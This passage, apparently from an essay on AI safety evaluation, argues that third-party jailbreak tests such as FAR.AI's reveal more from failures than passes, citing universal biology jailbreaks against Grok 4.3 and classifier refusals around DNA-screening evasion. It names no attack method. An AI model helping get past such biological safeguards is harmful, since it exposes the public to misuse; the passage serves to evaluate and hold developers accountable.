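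A good test score can hide a problem in the model. It would have done so for an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which relied on its classifiers to refuse help with evading DNA screening. Tests can also miss good practices. For example, Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so it can find and study successful attacks. This may limit the harm from a jailbreak, but it doesn't make the first successful attack harder.

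Jailbreak resistance is one of the few parts of a developer's safety work that outsiders can check for themselves. Safety ratings rely heavily on what companies publish, but publishing more doesn't help a model withstand FAR.AI's attacks. Jailbreak tests also check the safeguards leading developers rely on to justify releasing their best models.

This reply works better for bad results than for good ones. Suppose 90% of careful developers would pass a basic jailbreak test, and 50% of careless developers would also pass because customers or governments had pushed them to add filters. If a developer initially seems equally likely to be careful or careless, the chance that it is careful becomes 64% after a pass and 17% after a failure. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance will appear whenever careful developers rarely fail and careless ones often have other reasons to pass.

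A failure is most damaging when the developer has promised to guard against the danger and could have found the attack with little effort. Grok 4.3 failed in this way. xAI had acknowledged the biological risk of its best models by August 2025, yet nearly a year later FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks still included universal jailbreaks for biology. xAI had apparently corrected the weakness by Grok 4.5, although its grade for safety practices was still among the lowest in the index.
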